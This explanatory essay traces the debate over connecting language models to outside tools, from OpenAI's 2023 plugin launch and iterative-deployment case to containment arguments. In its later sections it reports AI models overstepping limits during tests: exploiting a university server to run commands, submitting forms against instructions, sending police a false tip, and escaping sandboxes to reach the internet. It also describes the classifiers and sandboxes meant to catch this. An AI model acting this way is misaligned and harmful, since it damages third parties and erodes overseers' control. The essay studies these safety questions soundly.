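Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had also urged caution, asking on Twitter whether people could "pause and think whether it is wise" to integrate language models deeply into the whole economy. He called the technology immature and warned of "a lot of correlated failures". If thousands of businesses rely on one model, for example, the same flaw can affect all of them at once.

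Willison (2023) quoted Leike's warning on 13 April, but the Center for AI Safety dates the tweet to about a week before the plugin launch. Leike was therefore not reacting to the public announcement, although he may have known what was coming. He objected to haste and did not ask for models to stay disconnected, so his warning only partly supports the case for containment.

### What a perfect sandbox would leave unanswered

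We can imagine a technical solution to each of the earlier objections, such as OpenAI building a sandbox that no program could escape or a plugin review that caught every dishonest developer. Neither would have satisfied people who wanted containment, because they were also thinking about the models that would come after GPT-4.

Suppose a small company lets an AI assistant read its email and pay its invoices. At first, an employee checks every payment. The assistant makes few mistakes, so the employee stops checking and moves to other work. Two years later, the provider replaces the model with a far more capable one. The new model can still read the email and pay invoices, and nobody checks its work. Every safeguard may have worked with the old model, but nobody decided that the new one was safe enough to have this access.

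The disagreement depends largely on whether companies can take tool access away later. If they can easily disconnect a dangerous model, connecting a weak one in 2023 gave up little containment. But if customers depend on the connection and competitors offer it too, companies will find it hard to disconnect a model when it is dangerous.

Hendrycks's prediction about competitors soon came true when Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier. OpenAI may not have caused this, because open-source projects such as LangChain were already helping developers connect models to other software. Kanjun Qiu, who ran a company developing AI agents, told WIRED that connected models were so useful that nobody could stop them. Even if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT disconnected, other developers would probably have connected their models before long.

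### The case for connecting models early

OpenAI's main reply was its policy of iterative deployment, which it explained in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), 13 days after the plugin launch.

The basic argument is that a laboratory can't predict everything people will do with a model. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* looked back on about two years of giving developers access to the company's models and reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. A company that had spent those years preparing in private might have built defences against the wrong dangers.

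OpenAI also pointed out that it kept some control by running the models itself, because it could watch for misuse and respond. It expected to learn more from real abuse than from theories about it. It thought society needed time to adjust, and that people could discuss AI more usefully once they had tried it. OpenAI also said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, because they followed instructions better.

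Tool access also had a possible safety benefit. In the plugin announcement, OpenAI wrote that models able to do thorough research might help with "scalable alignment", the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. When a model cites a web page, its supervisor can check the answer against that page.

OpenAI later explained the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, existing systems would teach developers little about the dangerous one, so it made sense to treat each of them with outsized caution, as OpenAI had done when it at first withheld an earlier model, GPT-2. It now expected AI to improve in steps, with each system providing lessons for the next, and so argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

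Applied to plugins, this is a serious argument against containment. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4 disconnected, it would have made its first mistakes with tool access using a stronger model. GPT-4 was too weak to do much on its own, so discovering in 2023 that web pages could hijack it risked relatively little harm. In an online discussion of the launch, even a critic of the commercial race preferred that the models "break now while stakes are low".

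Later events give this argument some support. OpenAI moved confirmation prompts into ChatGPT and began checking changes to approved plugins after outsiders exposed weaknesses in its earlier arrangements. But learning from use only works if the company acts on what it learns, and OpenAI took more than eight months to begin fixing the image leak that Rehberger reported.

Staged access also offered limited protection. The waitlist stage lasted only seven weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in March 2023 that people had found more than 80 hidden plugins and could use them because the only checks were on the user's side. Even strict staging would have limited how many people a fault could affect, but not what a model could do through a single connection.

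### No rule for staying disconnected

OpenAI called third-party plugins a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". It was comparing ways to connect a model and assumed that the model should be connected.

OpenAI did not mention plugins in its April post. It promised to be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models and said it might sometimes need longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. It also wanted governments and AI companies to make sure nobody cut corners to get ahead. In these commitments, OpenAI did not specify any ability or test result that would lead it to withhold tools from a model.

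OpenAI came closer in its later statement. It accepted that a future model's risks might become unacceptable despite its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, put it into a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release only what the model had produced, such as a drug design. These measures would amount to containment, but OpenAI said only that it "may" take them and did not say what would trigger them. Its Preparedness Framework did have triggers, but they governed the development and release of models, not which tools a released model could use.

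In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to the later statement, Mowshowitz wrote that "we will inevitably respond too late." He thought the GPT-2 episode illustrated the problem. OpenAI had looked silly for withholding a harmless model, and he thought people who remembered only that, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake, would draw a dangerous lesson from it.

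His objection is strongest for harms that cannot be undone. A company can refund a customer for an unwanted flight booking and learn from the mistake, but it may not get a second chance if a much stronger model uses its access to do something irreversible.

### Had developers already ended containment?

Mowshowitz harshly criticized the plugin launch in 2023, but he also made one of the best arguments that it changed little. Since June 2020, OpenAI had been selling access to its models through an API, which lets one program use another. Any developer could write a program that sent the model's text to a search engine, a bank or another copy of the model, then fed the result back. Mowshowitz reasoned that if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the API had already created the danger, and plugins only saved people some effort.

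Events soon supported the technical part of this, since neither MarcoCardoso's imitation of plugins nor Auto-GPT needed OpenAI's plugin system.

Mowshowitz nevertheless saw four ways in which plugins could add to the risk:

- **Easier use:** people who couldn't program could now give a model access to their accounts, and might trust it more because the feature came from OpenAI.
- **More tools:** plugins were easier to build than a separate application and could reach far more people, so developers would make more of them.
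- **Bad habits:** everyone involved might get used to giving models access without thinking about it much.
- **Better use of tools:** OpenAI could train its models to use plugins well, which an outside developer could not do for ChatGPT's users.

At first he assumed that OpenAI only described the plugins to the model in its prompt. Then he read a blog post by Wolfram, a launch partner, which explained that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to recognise when to call the plugin. He thought this made the system substantially stronger than the improvised alternatives, but he still doubted that it fundamentally changed what a skilled developer could do.

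The rapid growth of the plugin store, and later of GPT actions, confirmed the prediction that developers would make more tools. Developers had been able to connect models to tools through the API for three years, but plugins and their successors made this common.

The argument from API access therefore weakens the claim that plugins alone ended containment, but it does not show that containment was worthless. Someone who valued containment could reply that OpenAI should also have been more careful with the API. That would have been a much larger demand, affecting most of the company's business with developers.

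### The dispute over who had asked for a box

Readers of Mowshowitz's post argued about whether AI safety researchers had any right to complain. One commenter recalled that when optimists suggested keeping a dangerous AI in a box, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had argued that it would get out. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was right, but believed the optimists had wrongly concluded that they shouldn't bother with boxes. Safety researchers, the commenter said, were then shocked when companies connected their models to the internet.

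This commenter wondered whether a strong campaign for containment would have delayed Bing Chat and plugins by a year or two, but said nobody could know. Still, it seemed strange to the commenter to complain that companies had not done something "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen'".

Another commenter claimed to have suggested the year before that a general AI be trained on data containing no information about humans or computers, then run in a sandbox. Its owners could sell its products after checking them for hidden dangers, while researchers studied it and wiped its memory when necessary. Safety researchers had objected that this would gain only a little time and would fail against an AI far more intelligent than people. By 2023, the commenter said, some of them thought the plan sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

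Someone asked how the plan's AI, knowing nothing about people, could make anything people would want to buy, and whether it might work out that people existed anyway. The proposer suggested it could make strategy games and detailed virtual landscapes, and thought narrower systems should do medical research. Another supporter of simulated boxes said neglecting them was the alignment community's largest failure, but conceded that companies would have resisted them because they wanted the most capable models possible.

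The Center for AI Safety described boxing as a prominent proposal, so the claim that no one had asked for containment was too strong. But the commenters identified a weakness in the critics' position. Many critics had spent years explaining why a box would eventually fail, and far fewer had explained why an imperfect one was still worth having. One commenter now made that case, writing that a flawed barrier could slow a dangerous system, limit the damage or give people a warning.

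### Companies disconnect their own tests

In 2026, developers began cutting models off from the internet in the place where they had most control, their own training and testing.

Anthropic acted in stages. At the end of August, it described a new safeguard in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In one of the incidents behind this work, an outside company had misconfigured a test environment and left it open to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

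On 9 October, Anthropic extended its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations after finding more cases of Claude doing things on real websites that nobody intended. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes these cases. In one, after a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw there, and ran commands on the server to finish its calculations.

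Other cases needed no technical skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before finally submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a separate test, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic judged the real-world effects of all these cases to be minimal and described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

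The police tip also shows a limit of learning from use, because a developer can't correct a problem it hasn't noticed. Claude sent the tip on 18 July in Anthropic's own evaluations, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

Anthropic's suspension of internet access in internal evaluations is the clearest example of a containment rule from a leading developer. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped using them. In tests, its new blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases, but it kept the restriction. OpenAI did the reverse in 2023, connecting its models to tools first and improving many of the safeguards later.

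OpenAI took a similar step after several agents working on a spreadsheet could not open one another's files, so they uploaded it to a public website and downloaded it from there. OpenAI repaired the faulty file system and later switched off live internet access during training, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*.

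Other events of 2026 support the old argument that containment fails. Besides the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, though it was supposed to keep them private, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports. A sandbox that could hold GPT-4 may not hold a model that is good at finding security flaws.

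Containment still has some use despite these escapes. A contained model has to do something conspicuous to get out, which gives staff a clear sign of trouble if they are watching, whereas a model with permanent internet access can do the same harm without crossing any boundary.

The new restrictions also did not extend to the companies' products. Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that "neither is stopping". On 2 December, less than two months after Anthropic's suspension, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to Plus subscribers.

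Developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to test its abilities, and they test models before they finish training them, whereas Dots come with approval rules and monitoring. These are reasons to treat tests and products differently. But customers could already use Haiku 4.5, and it submitted forms by mistake, which took no advanced hacking skills.

Dots are also close to what the critics predicted about later models. They give GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than GPT-4, far wider access to people's accounts than GPT-4 had through plugins. OpenAI added safeguards as its models became more capable, but it also gave them more connections.

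OpenAI did not answer the containment objection in 2023. It explained how it would connect its models to tools, but not when it would keep a model disconnected. The restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 partly answer the objection for training and testing, but not for the agents they sell to the public.
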